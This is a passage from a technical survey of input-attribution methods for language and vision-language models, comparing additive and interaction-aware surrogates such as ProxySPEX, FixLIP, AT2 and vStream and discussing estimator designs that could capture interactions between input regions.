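ProxySPEX draws masks uniformly at random and runs the model once for each. It then fits boosted trees to the outputs, using cross-validation to choose their depth and number. A recursive procedure computes the trees' exact Fourier expansion without running the language model again. ProxySPEX keeps the largest weights in this expansion. On reviews and captioned images, about 200 of them are enough to match the accuracy of the full set of trees. A final regression re-estimates those weights from the original outputs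 if doing so lowers the cross-validation error.

The number of masks is $\alpha K \log_2 K$ for $K$ regions, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8, which gives 768 to 3,072 masks for 64 regions and 4,096 to 16,384 for 256. Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO on film reviews, DROP, HotpotQA and captioned images from MS COCO. ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful on average, depending on the number of masks. The gap widened with more masks because LASSO levelled off while ProxySPEX kept improving, as one would expect if LASSO had reached the limit of what an additive model can capture. SPEX could compete with LASSO only at the largest numbers of masks.

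Removing the regions ProxySPEX selected also changed the output over 20 per cent more than removing the regions LASSO selected. So the interactions help identify important regions as well as predict the output for random masks. How far this extends to bigger models is unclear. The main text lists 8-billion-parameter Llama models for the two question-answering tasks, but the appendix lists the 3-billion-parameter model used for SPEX.

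In the appendix, surrogates were compared using the same masks, and boosted trees predicted sentiment scores better than a small neural network, a random forest or LASSO. The neural network could also represent interactions, so a learned estimator that can represent them may still fail to learn them from a limited number of masks.

Trees can miss an exclusive-or between two regions because they choose one split at a time. Neither region changes the average output by itself, so there is no reason to split on either. Butler and colleagues confirmed this problem by showing that boosted trees did poorly on artificial functions made up of ten random interactions among five regions each, with no interactions among fewer regions.

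### Images paired with text

Research on combined image and text models asked a coarser version of the question earlier. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does My Multimodal Model Learn Cross-Modal Interactions?*, treated the whole text and the whole image as two units. To measure their interaction, they ran a trained model on every combination of the texts $t$ and images $v$ in a dataset and replaced its output with

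$$\hat f(t, v) = \operatorname*{mean}_{v'} f(t, v') + \operatorname*{mean}_{t'} f(t', v) - \operatorname*{mean}_{t', v'} f(t', v')$$

This is the best additive fit over all the combinations, with inputs swapped rather than ablated. On seven classification tasks, the additive version was often about as accurate as the original model, even where the original had beaten simpler models. However, this result only concerns accuracy, and a model's scores can change considerably without changing which class it picks.

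Later work looks inside the image and the text. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, study CLIP and similar models. CLIP has two encoders, which turn an image and a caption into a list of numbers each, and its output is the cosine similarity of the two lists. Such an output can hardly be additive. Suppose the image's list were the sum of a vector $u_i$ for each kept patch and the caption's list the sum of a vector $w_j$ for each kept word. Their dot product would then be

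$$\Bigl(\sum_i m_i u_i\Bigr) \cdot \Bigl(\sum_j m_j w_j\Bigr) = \sum_{i,j} m_i m_j \,(u_i \cdot w_j)$$

which consists entirely of interactions between patches and words. Real encoders are more complicated. Ablated tokens still leave something behind, which creates effects of single patches and words, and dividing by the lengths of the lists makes patches interact with one another.

FixLIP, the method of Baniecki and colleagues, fits all of these terms together. Its surrogate adds a constant, a score for each patch and word, and a term for each pair. The fit minimises the squared error over masks that keep each token with probability $p$. Because the two encoders run separately, FixLIP can mask the image and the caption independently, encode each version once, and compare every masked image with every masked caption. With a thousand versions of each, two thousand encodings give a million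 outputs. The experiments used about two million outputs per image and caption. An input with 196 patches and 30 words still has 25,425 pairs, so for large inputs FixLIP computes pair terms only for a subset, such as those among the 72 tokens with the highest scores.

On MS COCO, Baniecki and colleagues used the surrogate to choose which tokens to insert or delete, and tracked the similarity between 1,000 images and their captions. FixLIP separated important from unimportant tokens better than first-order methods, which give each token a single score. It also found tokens whose removal increased the similarity. The results were broadly similar on a larger CLIP model and on SigLIP-2, a newer encoder, although faithfulness fell as the number of tokens grew.

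For ImageNet-1k, each input is a grid of four photographs with a caption that names one to four of the objects shown. The score is the share of total interaction weight with the correct sign, which is positive between a word and the patches showing its object, and negative between that word and the other patches.

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (gradient-based, first-order) | 0.68 | 0.28 |
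| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Slopes of the best additive fit | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| XCLIP (second-order) | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FixLIP, $p = 0.5$ | 0.81 | 0.83 |

First-order methods are unlikely to do well on this test when the caption names several objects. They give each patch one score regardless of the word, so they cannot link one word to the top left photograph and another to the bottom right. The test therefore shows that pair terms carry information that a single map cannot represent, but it does not measure how much better pair terms predict the model's output.

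Finding the right pairs of patches and words is not enough to predict what an ablation will do, as XCLIP shows. This second-order attribution method for dual encoders, by Möller and colleagues, uses derivatives of the model to score pairs of one patch and one word. It has the highest score in the table when the caption names four objects, but it did poorly on the insertion and deletion test, and its predictions for random masks had a rank correlation of only about 0.5 with the real similarities. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this to XCLIP leaving out the effects of single tokens and the interactions within the image or within the caption.

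Pair terms can also expose mistakes. For one picture of parking meters, the strongest interaction connected the word "doll" in the caption with an image patch showing the word "dollar". A first-order map could have highlighted both, but it would not have shown that CLIP was matching them with each other.

### The effect of the output scale

These studies measure different outputs. *ContextCite* uses the logit of the response, SPEX uses the logit of the positive class for reviews and the average log-probability per token for generated answers, and FixLIP uses a cosine similarity. The table compares the interaction of two regions on three scales. The first column gives the model's probability of the answer with neither region, each region alone, and both.

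| Probabilities | Interaction in logit | In log-probability | In probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27%, 88%, 88%, 99% | 0 | −1.07 | −0.50 |
| 5%, 15%, 15%, 45% | 0.32 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3%, 5%, 6%, 82% (the sales chart) | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.74 |

In the first row, each region adds 3 to the logit regardless of the other. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so on the other two scales the second region appears to add less than the first, as if the two were partly redundant. In the sales chart, the interaction is strong enough to be positive on every scale, but the share of variance that a sum explains still varies with the scale, from 81 per cent in log-probability to 76 per cent in the logit and 69 per cent in probability.

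The choice of output scale is unlikely to explain why *ContextCite* finds additive models adequate and SPEX does not. The logit is $\log p - \log(1-p)$, and the second term is close to zero when $p$ is tiny, as it is for any long response. In the news summaries of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, most logits lie between −25 and −250, where the logit and the log-probability agree to at least ten decimal places. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens of a fixed answer divides every output by the same number, so the share of variance explained does not change. The choice of scale matters more for classifiers and for short answers that remain likely under many masks.

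### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The task is the clearest cause. *ContextCite* used the same model and procedure on two tasks, and the median correlation was 0.95 for news summaries but 0.81 for Natural Questions. A summary sentence often restates one or two sentences of the article, whereas an answer may depend on several passages together. The Wikipedia articles are also about three times as long as the news stories, so length may explain part of the difference.

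The metrics also differ, since 0.81 is a correlation and 0.45 is an explained variance. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.66, which narrows the gap.

The effect of region size is harder to isolate, because SPEX uses words for two tasks and sentences for the third. The number of regions has no consistent effect. Sums explain less of the variance as film reviews get longer, but more as the contexts in DROP and HotpotQA grow.

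The fraction of the input that the masks remove may matter more than either. *ContextCite*, SPEX and ProxySPEX all remove half of the regions on average, while FixLIP lets the user choose. Baniecki and colleagues prove that when every token stays with probability $p$, the first-order score of token $i$ is $e_i + p \sum_j e_{ij}$, its own term plus $p$ times the sum of its pair terms. For the 2021 bar in the sales chart, the score is 0.4 + 2.2$p$, which is 1.5 when half the regions stay and approaches the leave-one-out effect of 2.6 as $p$ approaches 1. As in the AND example, the sum becomes more accurate as $p$ rises, and at $p = 0.9$ it explains 97 per cent of the chart's variance. Using a sum to predict the effect of removing only one or two regions therefore loses less accuracy than the SPEX results suggest.

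Heavy masking may even produce interactions that have little to do with how the model handles ordinary text. SPEX replaces each removed word or sentence with a placeholder for an unknown token, so the model reads passages with half their content missing. Baniecki and colleagues raise the same concern about images and captions, which become unrecognisable when too many tokens are removed, and they introduced $p$ partly for this reason. In their insertion and deletion tests, fitting with $p = 0.7$ worked better when up to half of the input was missing, and $p = 0.3$ when more was missing. An estimator trained at one masking rate may therefore perform poorly at another.

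### Image regions in a model that writes text

Of the studies discussed here, only *SPEX* measures interactions between image regions in a model that generates text, and it does so for a single image. FixLIP and the MS COCO results of ProxySPEX concern CLIP, which outputs only a similarity score, so they do not establish how much interactions matter in a model that answers questions about a picture.

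Kang, Butler and colleagues divided an image of a dog with a basketball into a grid of 48 cells and asked the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B what the image showed. They then blurred different combinations of cells and measured the log-probability of the original answer, "A dog playing with a basketball." Cells showing the dog and cells showing the ball had positive interactions, so together they supported the answer by more than the sum of their separate effects. Different parts of the dog had negative interactions, as happens when parts provide redundant information.

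Both signs make sense, since the answer mentions the dog and the ball together, and the model can recognise a dog from only some of its parts. However, Kang, Butler and colleagues don't report how much of the variance a sum explains for this image. Blurring is also a weaker ablation than blocking attention. The experiment therefore shows such interactions exist in a text-generating model, but doesn't estimate how much accuracy an additive estimator of image regions loses by ignoring them.

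## How is a linear estimator trained on attention weights?

The baseline for any non-linear estimator is an additive one, which takes almost no compute to run. The additive estimators AT2 (for text) and vStream (for images) score a region by a weighted sum of its attention features. They learn the coefficients from ablations because raw attention weights have often proved unreliable as explanations.

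### Why raw attention weights mislead

Early work on vision transformers used the attention weights of the last layer to measure each token's importance. *SkipPLUS* (2024) recounts that later studies questioned this practice because attention is only a small part of each transformer block. Information can also travel through the MLP layers and the residual connections, which carry a token's state directly from one layer to the next.

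Researchers on language models had a similar dispute. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues' summary, Jain and Wallace found in *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients. They could also often change the weights without changing the output much. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* (2019) that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that attention weights do predict the effect of setting them to zero, but that gradients predict it better.

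The usual approach for large models was to average the attention weights over all layers and heads. In the *ContextCite* experiments, this average worked nearly as well as a per-input surrogate for some models but badly for others.

Averaging treats all attention heads alike, although they attend to very different things. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) reviews evidence from the language model BERT. Some of its heads attend to a token at a fixed distance, while others follow particular grammatical relations, and no single head covers several relations.

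In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the small language model Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report and lists all three distances, 27, 21 and 25 yards. One attention head in layer 19 attends strongly to these numbers in the report, while two other heads attend to seemingly unrelated words. Averaged over all heads, attention is highest on an apparently arbitrary token.

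One remedy is to drop the unhelpful heads. *RCStat* (2025) ranks the heads by a statistic called relative contextualization and computes attributions from the top few. AT2 instead keeps every head and learns a coefficient for each.

### AT2: one coefficient per attention head

AT2 attributes one sentence of the response at a time. Let $Y$ be the tokens of that sentence, $R_k$ the tokens of region $k$, and $A_{t,i}^{(\ell,h)}$ the attention weight from generated token $t$ to input token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. The region's attention feature for that head is the total weight it receives from an average token of the sentence:

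$$a_k^{(\ell,h)} = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{t \in Y} \sum_{i \in R_k} A_{t,i}^{(\ell,h)}$$

The region's score is the weighted sum of these features, with one coefficient $w_{\ell h}$ per head.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues take 2,000 prompts with the model's responses. For each prompt they draw 32 masks that keep every region with probability ½, block attention to the ablated tokens, and measure the logit of the sentence's probability, the same scale as in *ContextCite*. The loss for one prompt is the negative Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the predicted and the measured values over its masks:

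$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\rho\Bigl(\bigl\{\hat f(m^{(j)})\bigr\}_{j=1}^{32},\ \bigl\{f(m^{(j)})\bigr\}_{j=1}^{32}\Bigr)$$

All coefficients start equal, so the estimator initially computes average attention. Each of the 1,000 training steps adjusts the coefficients using a batch of 512 prompts and one randomly chosen sentence from each response.

A correlation ignores the scale of the predictions and any constant added to them. Kang and colleagues, who use the same loss for vStream, show that maximising the correlation is equivalent to minimising the squared error after optimally rescaling and shifting the predictions, which leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the variance unexplained. The surrogate therefore needs no constant $b$, but its scores have no unit. Two prompts whose regions differ tenfold in their effects can have the same loss, so a reader can compare scores within a prompt but not safely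 between prompts.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues always train with single tokens as regions, but they found that the coefficients also work well for whole sentences. This is plausible because the formula defines attention to a sentence as the sum of the attention to its tokens, so the sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

### From attention weights to scores: an example

Suppose that the axes of the sales chart are always kept, that the two bars and the title can each be removed, and that the title has no effect on the answer. The model has only two attention heads. Head A attends mainly to the bars and head B mainly to the title. The numbers are again invented.

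| | 2021 bar | 2022 bar | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from head A | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Attention from head B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average attention | 0.195 | 0.26 | 0.305 |
| Score with coefficients 5 and 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.35 |

The title ranks first by average attention. Suppose training on many charts gives head A a coefficient of 5 and head B a coefficient of 0.5. The 2021 bar then scores 5 × 0.29 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 1.50, and the title ranks last with 5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.35. For the mask that keeps the 2022 bar and the title, the prediction is the sum of their scores, 1.70 + 0.35 = 2.05.

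Over all eight masks, the predictions from average attention correlate at 0.65 with the model's log-probabilities. The learned coefficients raise this to 0.89. No additive surrogate can exceed 0.90 on this chart, because the best additive fit explains 81 per cent of the variance and the correlation is the square root of that fraction. Better coefficients can correct the undue weight on the title but cannot represent the interaction between the two bars.

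### How well AT2 predicts ablations

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on two tasks. In the first, they attributed responses from Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini to a supplied text, such as a news article or a set of Wikipedia passages. In the second, they attributed the final response of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B to the reasoning it writes before responding. They compared AT2 with average attention, with the size of the gradient at each token, and with a per-input LASSO surrogate fitted to 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations. They measured the top-5 drop and the LDS on 400 examples per dataset.

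AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients. It performed about as well as per-input surrogates that used many ablations, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients trained on general instructions were about as good as coefficients trained on the task itself.

AT2's tie with the per-input surrogate means more when the text has fewer regions. With unlimited masks, the surrogate would approach the best additive fit, which AT2 cannot beat. But a text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 scores to estimate, and the surrogate's 256 masks cannot determine them all unless most are close to zero. AT2 estimates about as many coefficients from 64,000 masks. A tie on single tokens is therefore weak evidence that AT2 comes close to the best additive fit. The evidence is stronger for a few dozen sentences, because 256 masks are plenty for that many scores.

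Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested AT2 on HotpotQA by keeping only the highest-scoring supplied passages and having the model answer again. Over 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more with AT2 than with average attention or a per-input surrogate using 32 ablations. In the *SPEX* experiments, sums left about half of the variance on this dataset unexplained, so additive scores can identify the right passages even where they probably predict random ablations poorly.

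For Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 takes less than half as long as one ordinary run, including the time to recompute the attention weights, which fast implementations of attention do not store. Users can download trained coefficients for a few popular models instead of training their own, according to the package's PyPI page.

The main limitation, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues note, is that attention weights reflect only the "first-order effects" of ablations and leave out interactions between input tokens. Part of this limitation comes from summing one score per region, rather than from the weights. When a document states a fact twice, for instance, applying the softmax function to the original weights is enough to calculate how much removing one copy would raise the other's weight, but the sum cannot represent that change. In a deep model, however, an ablation also changes what later layers attend to,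 and those changes cannot be calculated from the weights for the complete input.

They mention another weakness, unrelated to interactions. Attention contributes to the probabilities of all the possible next words, not just the one the model produces. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 50 per cent and "dog" 40 per cent, it probably attends to evidence for both, so AT2 may credit the evidence for "dog" even though the model wrote "cat".

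### vStream: the same idea for image regions

vStream targets vision-language models that reason at length before answering. Their reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and Kang and colleagues want to show the user a map for each step while the model is still writing.

The regions come from clustering image patches by their features, which are computed by DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. Each patch starts as its own region. The clustering then repeatedly merges the two regions whose merger adds least to the variance within regions, until the remaining regions differ by more than a set threshold. A typical maths diagram has about 42 regions and a typical chart or web page about 75.

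The regions greatly affect the results. Using CLIP features instead of DINOv3 features lowered one model's LDS from 0.72 to 0.63, a drop larger than the gap between vStream and its closest competitors.

vStream's attention features differ from AT2's in one detail. vStream divides the attention to a region by the number of tokens in it, whereas AT2 adds it up. If a region of 40 tokens and a region of 4 receive the same attention per token, vStream gives them the same score, although ablating the larger one removes ten times as much attention. Large regions such as backgrounds may therefore get scores that are too low.

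Training works as it does for AT2, with one coefficient per layer and head, 32 random masks per example and the Pearson loss. The target is the log-probability of a span of text, usually one reasoning step. Kang and colleagues use 2,000 examples, all questions that the model answered correctly, and report about 4.5 hours of computation on a single GPU. Half as many examples would have been nearly enough, since an estimator trained on 1,000 reached 95 per cent of the performance of one trained on 10,000.

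Their formula and their code use different signs. The formula marks a kept region with +1 and an ablated one with −1, while the code appears to mark ablated regions with 1 and kept ones with 0. Under the convention used so far, the prediction is $\sum_k m_k s_k$, as in AT2. Replacing 0 and 1 by −1 and +1 gives

$$\sum_k (2m_k - 1)\,s_k = 2\sum_k m_k s_k - \sum_k s_k$$

This only rescales and shifts the prediction, so the Pearson loss does not change. Reversing the sign of the mask also makes no difference if the target is the drop in log-probability instead of the log-probability itself.

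While the model writes, vStream stores the attention weights from the text to the image. As soon as the model finishes a reasoning step, a separate process averages the weights for that step, applies the coefficients and shows the map, while the model continues with the next step. To draw finer detail, vStream divides each region's score among its patches in proportion to DINOv3's attention to them. The finer detail therefore reflects DINOv3's attention rather than ablations of the model that vStream explains.

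### Results on four vision-language models

Kang and colleagues compared vStream with five alternatives on questions about maths, science, documents, code and everyday photographs. AttnLRP passes credit back from the output through the network, layer by layer. TAM multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector that the attention head reads from that patch. The table gives the LDS and then the top-5 drop, averaged over the five categories.

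| Method | Qwen3-VL-8B | GLM-4.1V-9B | MiMo-VL-7B | Cosmos-Reason1-7B | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 / 0.10 | 0.31 / 0.12 | 0.29 / 0.14 | 0.30 / 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Raw attention | 0.40 / 0.29 | 0.41 / 0.31 | 0.40 / 0.31 | 0.41 / 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Input gradient | 0.64 / 0.76 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.64 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.78 | 2.5–3.1 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.69 / 0.84 | 0.70 / 0.91 | 0.71 / 0.89 | 2.3–2.8 |
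| TAM | 0.69 / 0.99 | 0.68 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 0.95 | 0.69 / 0.96 | 1.7–2.1 |
| vStream | 0.72 / 1.00 | 0.70 / 0.98 | 0.70 / 1.02 | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.02–0.03 |

vStream is about as faithful as the best slow methods and much faster. Its LDS is within 0.01 of AttnLRP's on every model, and its top-5 drop exceeds TAM's by 0.01 to 0.07. It needs roughly a hundredth of AttnLRP's time. A top-5 drop of 1.00 corresponds to a fall in the probability of the text to 37 per cent of its original value.

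The improvement over raw attention is large, but it may not come entirely from the learned coefficients. The raw-attention baseline sums the attention within a region, while vStream averages it, so the two also treat region size differently.

Random scores reach an LDS of about 0.3 instead of 0. If the scores are all positive, their sum grows with the number of regions that a mask keeps. The answer also tends to be more likely when the model can use more of the image. The sum and the answer's likelihood are therefore correlated even if the scores carry no information about individual regions. Raw attention reaches 0.40, only a little better than random scores.

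Kang and colleagues also compared vStream with a method that removes parts of the image one by one and uses the measured effects as scores. Measuring the effects took 150 milliseconds per token and gave an average LDS of 0.72 and an average top-5 drop of 1.02. vStream predicts the effects instead, which took 2.1 milliseconds per token and gave only slightly lower averages of 0.70 and 1.00.

The LDS of 0.72 is also indirect evidence that regions interact, assuming that the comparison ablated the same regions in the same way as the test. If the models were additive, exact leave-one-out effects would rank all masks correctly and the LDS would be 1. The result does not show how well the best additive fit would do, because leave-one-out effects are not the best additive scores when regions interact.

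vStream's errors probably do not all come from interactions. An additive surrogate with freely chosen scores could match every single-region drop exactly, but vStream's predictions for single regions have an $R^2$ of 0.65 with the measured drops. Some of the unexplained variance may come from the attention features, or from using the same coefficients for all images. Training on masks that remove half the image and using a loss that does not fix the scale across images could also contribute.

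### Other tasks and wrong answers

A vStream estimator trained on one kind of image works less well on others. On Qwen3-VL, an estimator trained only on maths had an LDS of 0.54 and a top-5 drop of 0.48 on documents, compared with 0.70 and 0.78 for one trained on documents. The maths-trained estimator still beat raw attention, which had 0.42 and 0.33. Estimators transferred better between maths and science, with an LDS of 0.62 to 0.63, perhaps because both use diagrams. An estimator trained on a mixture of all five categories had an LDS between 0.69 and 0.75 on each of them.

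Kang and colleagues also applied an estimator to medical scans without retraining it. Its LDS of 0.67 and top-5 drop of 0.84 were close to those of AttnLRP (0.66 and 0.79) and TAM (0.63 and 0.88). An unfamiliar kind of image therefore does not always make the estimator perform worse, and the dense text of documents may be especially difficult for it.

Each model needs its own estimator, because head 4 of layer 19 in one model has no counterpart in another. AT2's coefficients also don't follow a common pattern across models. The large ones are concentrated in the middle layers for Phi-3.5-mini but spread over most of the network for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B. In vStream, all four models have their largest coefficients in the early to middle layers.

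The $R^2$ of vStream's predictions stays stable throughout reasoning that leads to a correct answer, but starts to fall about 20 per cent of the way through reasoning that leads to a wrong one. This is a more serious problem, since wrong answers are the ones a developer most wants to understand.

Kang and colleagues interpret this fall as an early warning that the reasoning is going wrong. But they train the estimator only on correctly answered questions, and they acknowledge that this may make it less accurate on incorrect reasoning. The fall could therefore reflect attention patterns that the estimator wasn't trained on, as well as a change in how the model uses the image. Training another estimator on incorrect reasoning would help separate the two explanations. The signal also takes a lot of computation to obtain, because $R^2$ requires the ablations that vStream is meant to avoid.

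Kang and colleagues get a second warning signal without ablations by tracking how the predicted effects of all regions change from one reasoning step to the next. In unsuccessful reasoning, these changes add up to about twice as much, and the predictions wander more. After 30 per cent of the reasoning, the amount of wandering separates failures from successes with an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since the predictions are less accurate for wrong answers, some of this wandering may come from estimator error rather than changes in what the model relies on.

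### The argument for linearity

Why should a weighted sum of attention weights predict the effect of an ablation at all? Kang and colleagues start from how an attention head computes its output. At text position $t$, the output is a sum over the image tokens, and the part that comes from region $k$ is

$$\sum_{i \in R_k} A_{t,i}\, v_i$$

where the value vector $v_i$ is the content that the head reads from token $i$. The attention weights control how much of this content gets through, so ablating a region with high weights should usually have a large effect.

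This gives a reason to expect a correlation, but not a linear relationship. To justify a linear relationship, they assume that the average effect of a mask is a linear function of the sum of the features of the regions it keeps. Under this assumption, they prove that maximising the Pearson correlation recovers the right coefficients up to a common factor. They connect the assumption with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information so that a linear function can extract it. They note that the assumption is empirical and not guaranteed to hold for a given model.

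The argument leaves out the value vectors. Using one coefficient per head treats equal attention weights from that head as equally important, whichever tokens receive them, but two tokens with the same weight can contribute very different vectors. TAM takes the length of these vectors into account, while AT2 and vStream ignore it. A more flexible function of the attention weights could make up for the missing information only where the weights happen to indicate what the vectors contain.

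Since the combined features are a sum over the kept regions, a linear function of them is additive in the mask, so it cannot represent interactions between regions. The assumption can hold for a model with interactions only if these average out over examples with the same combined features. They may still be large on a single image, a limitation that Kang and colleagues concede. They suggest non-linear heads as a remedy but caution that these may reduce interpretability and make training less stable. When they replaced the weighted sum with an MLP, $R^2$ rose only from 0.65 to 0.67.

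## Can an MLP or attention head on the same features capture interactions?

An MLP or an attention head can capture interactions only if the mask enters the calculation before the non-linear step. Kang and colleagues suggest trying an MLP or an attention-based predictor but do not say where the mask would enter.

### Where the mask enters

All the designs below start from the attention features $a_k$ of each region, taken from one run on the complete input. In the formulas, $g$ is an MLP.

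| Design | Prediction for mask $m$ |
|---|---|
| Per-region MLP | $b + \sum_k m_k\, g(a_k)$ |
| Contextual scores | $b + \sum_k m_k\, s_k(a_1, \dots, a_K)$ |
| Pooled MLP | $g\bigl(\sum_k m_k a_k\bigr)$ |
| Masked attention | $\dfrac{\sum_k m_k e^{u_k} s_k}{e^{u_0} + \sum_k m_k e^{u_k}}$ |
| Pair terms | $b + \sum_k m_k s_k + \sum_{i<j} m_i m_j\, t(a_i, a_j)$ |

Contextual scores come from self-attention, which updates each region's features with a weighted average of all regions' features, so each score can depend on the whole image. In masked attention, the head computes a weight $e^{u_k}$ and a score $s_k$ from the features of region $k$. The weight $e^{u_0}$ represents the parts of the input that no mask removes, such as the question.

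### Better scores, but still a sum

In the per-region MLP and the contextual scores, the mask determines which scores are added but does not change their values. The terms therefore cancel as in any additive surrogate, leaving zero interaction for every pair of regions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define the general form of their estimator as the inner product of the mask and a score function that may depend on the prompt, all the regions and the response. The estimator would therefore remain additive even if a larger network, such as a transformer, replaced AT2's weighted sum.

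Contextual scores can still be better. In the earlier question about a film director's country of birth, two sentences name the director and a third gives the birthplace. The best additive fit gives each naming sentence a score of 0.25 and the birthplace sentence 0.75. In a shorter document that names the director only once, the naming sentence and the birthplace sentence should have equal scores because both are necessary.

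If each sentence receives the same attention in both documents, a per-region MLP must give it the same score in both. Equal scores for all sentences, which are right for the shorter document, explain only 56 per cent of the variance in the longer one. Self-attention could detect the second naming sentence and lower the scores of both naming sentences, which would raise this to 73 per cent. The remaining 27 per cent is interaction, which no additive design can explain.

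The gain from self-attention may be smaller in practice, because the softmax in the explained model already makes the features depend on context. If the two naming sentences split the attention that one of them would receive alone, a plain weighted sum halves their scores and explains 71 per cent of the variance without a non-linear head.

### An MLP on pooled features

The pooled MLP adds up the features of the kept regions first and applies the curved function to the total. Take one attention head that attends equally to two regions, and scale its pooled attention $z$ so that each kept region contributes 1. A single rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, is enough for all three of the basic two-region patterns:

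| Regions kept | $z$ | OR: $z - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$ | AND: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$ | Exclusive-or: $z - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A more general version transforms each region's features before summing them, which gives $g(\sum_k m_k h(a_k))$. This is the Deep Sets architecture, a standard way to build a network whose input is a set.

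The weakness of pooling is that the total does not record which regions contributed to it. If the other kept regions contribute $z_0$, the interaction of regions $i$ and $j$ is approximately

$$I_{ij} \approx g''(z_0)\, a_i a_j$$

for a smooth $g$ and small attention values. It depends on how much attention each region receives and on how strongly $g$ curves at that point. Two copies of one fact therefore get the same predicted interaction as two complementary facts, if the attention to them is the same.

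The film question shows how much this can limit an estimator. The table gives the largest share of variance that each design can explain over the eight masks. In the first column, all three sentences have identical features. In the second column, one attention head attends only to the naming sentences and another only to the birthplace sentence.

| Design | Identical features | Separate heads |
|---|---|---|
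| Per-region MLP or contextual scores | 56% | 73% |
| Pair terms | 58% | 93% |
| Pooled MLP | 64% | 100% |

When the sentences have identical features, the pooled MLP's prediction can depend only on how many sentences are kept. Three masks keep two sentences, and the model answers correctly under two of those masks, so the best single prediction for all three is 2/3. Self-attention does not help either, because it gives regions with identical features identical scores unless the head also receives their positions.

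With separate heads, let $z_A$ be the pooled attention to the naming sentences and $z_B$ the attention to the birthplace sentence. Then the function $\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(z_A - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_A - 1) + z_B - 1\bigr)$ is correct for every mask. Better features also help the additive designs. A sum that uses them explains more (73 per cent) than the pooled MLP does without them (64 per cent).

### Masked attention and pair terms

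Masked attention imitates the softmax in the explained model. In the earlier example of a fact stated twice, an estimator exactly reproduces the interaction of −0.53 if it uses the attention head's own weights and gives each copy a score of 1.

However, a single step of masked attention cannot represent AND. The prediction with neither region is 0. For it to stay at 0 when only one region is present, $s_i$ and $s_j$ must both be 0, but then the prediction with both regions is also 0 rather than 1. An MLP after the attention step removes this limit. If each region has the same weight as the rest of the input and a score of 1, the pooled value rises from 0 to 0.5 to 0.67 as the regions are added, and an MLP can turn these values into 0, 0 and 1. The Set Transformer, an attention-based architecture for sets, also has attention layers between set members before pooling.

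Contextual scores and masked attention can look almost the same in code. Their self-attention layers can be identical, and the difference is whether those layers include the ablated regions. If they exclude those regions, the scores change with the mask, so the estimator can capture interactions. The estimator then has to run once for each mask, although the large model still runs only once.

Pair terms state the interactions explicitly, but there are many of them, 1,225 for 50 regions. A general formula such as $t(a_i, a_j) = a_i^\top W a_j$ also needs over 660,000 weights when each region has 1,152 attention features. A cheaper option is to multiply learned functions of the single regions:

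$$t(a_i, a_j) = \sum_r c_r\, h_r(a_i)\, h_r(a_j)$$

The coefficients $c_r$ need both signs. Two copies of a fact have similar features, so their products are positive, but their interaction should be negative. The estimator can also add up all the pairs without listing them, because

$$\sum_{i<j} m_i m_j h_i h_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\bigl(\textstyle\sum_i m_i h_i\bigr)^2 - \sum_i m_i h_i^2\Bigr]$$

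Konstantinov and Utkin (2021) use products for the same reason in *Attention-like feature explanation for tabular data*. Their system, AFEX, explains models that take a table of features, such as a patient's measurements. It trains several small networks for each feature and multiplies their outputs to represent pairs, so it doesn't need a separate network for every pair. An attention-like step then sets the weights of the single and paired functions. In their experiments, the best version of this step was a linear regression that AFEX solves again at each pass. AFEX takes feature values as input rather than a mask and attention weights, so its results do not show whether attention weights contain enough information about interactions.

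### What the attention features leave out

A head that can represent interactions may still learn none if the features do not indicate which kind is present. Suppose that two regions are both necessary in half of the training inputs (AND) and interchangeable in the other half (OR), and that the attention features are the same in both halves. Any head must then make the same prediction for both, and the best prediction is the average of the two patterns, which is 0 with neither region, 0.5 with one and 1 with both. Because this average is additive, a pooled MLP trained on these inputs would learn zero interaction with either a squared-error or a Pearson loss, even though it could represent each pattern on its own.

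Real features contain over a thousand numbers per region, and some attention heads may well respond differently to copies than to complementary facts. But AT2 and vStream discard several clues when they build the features.

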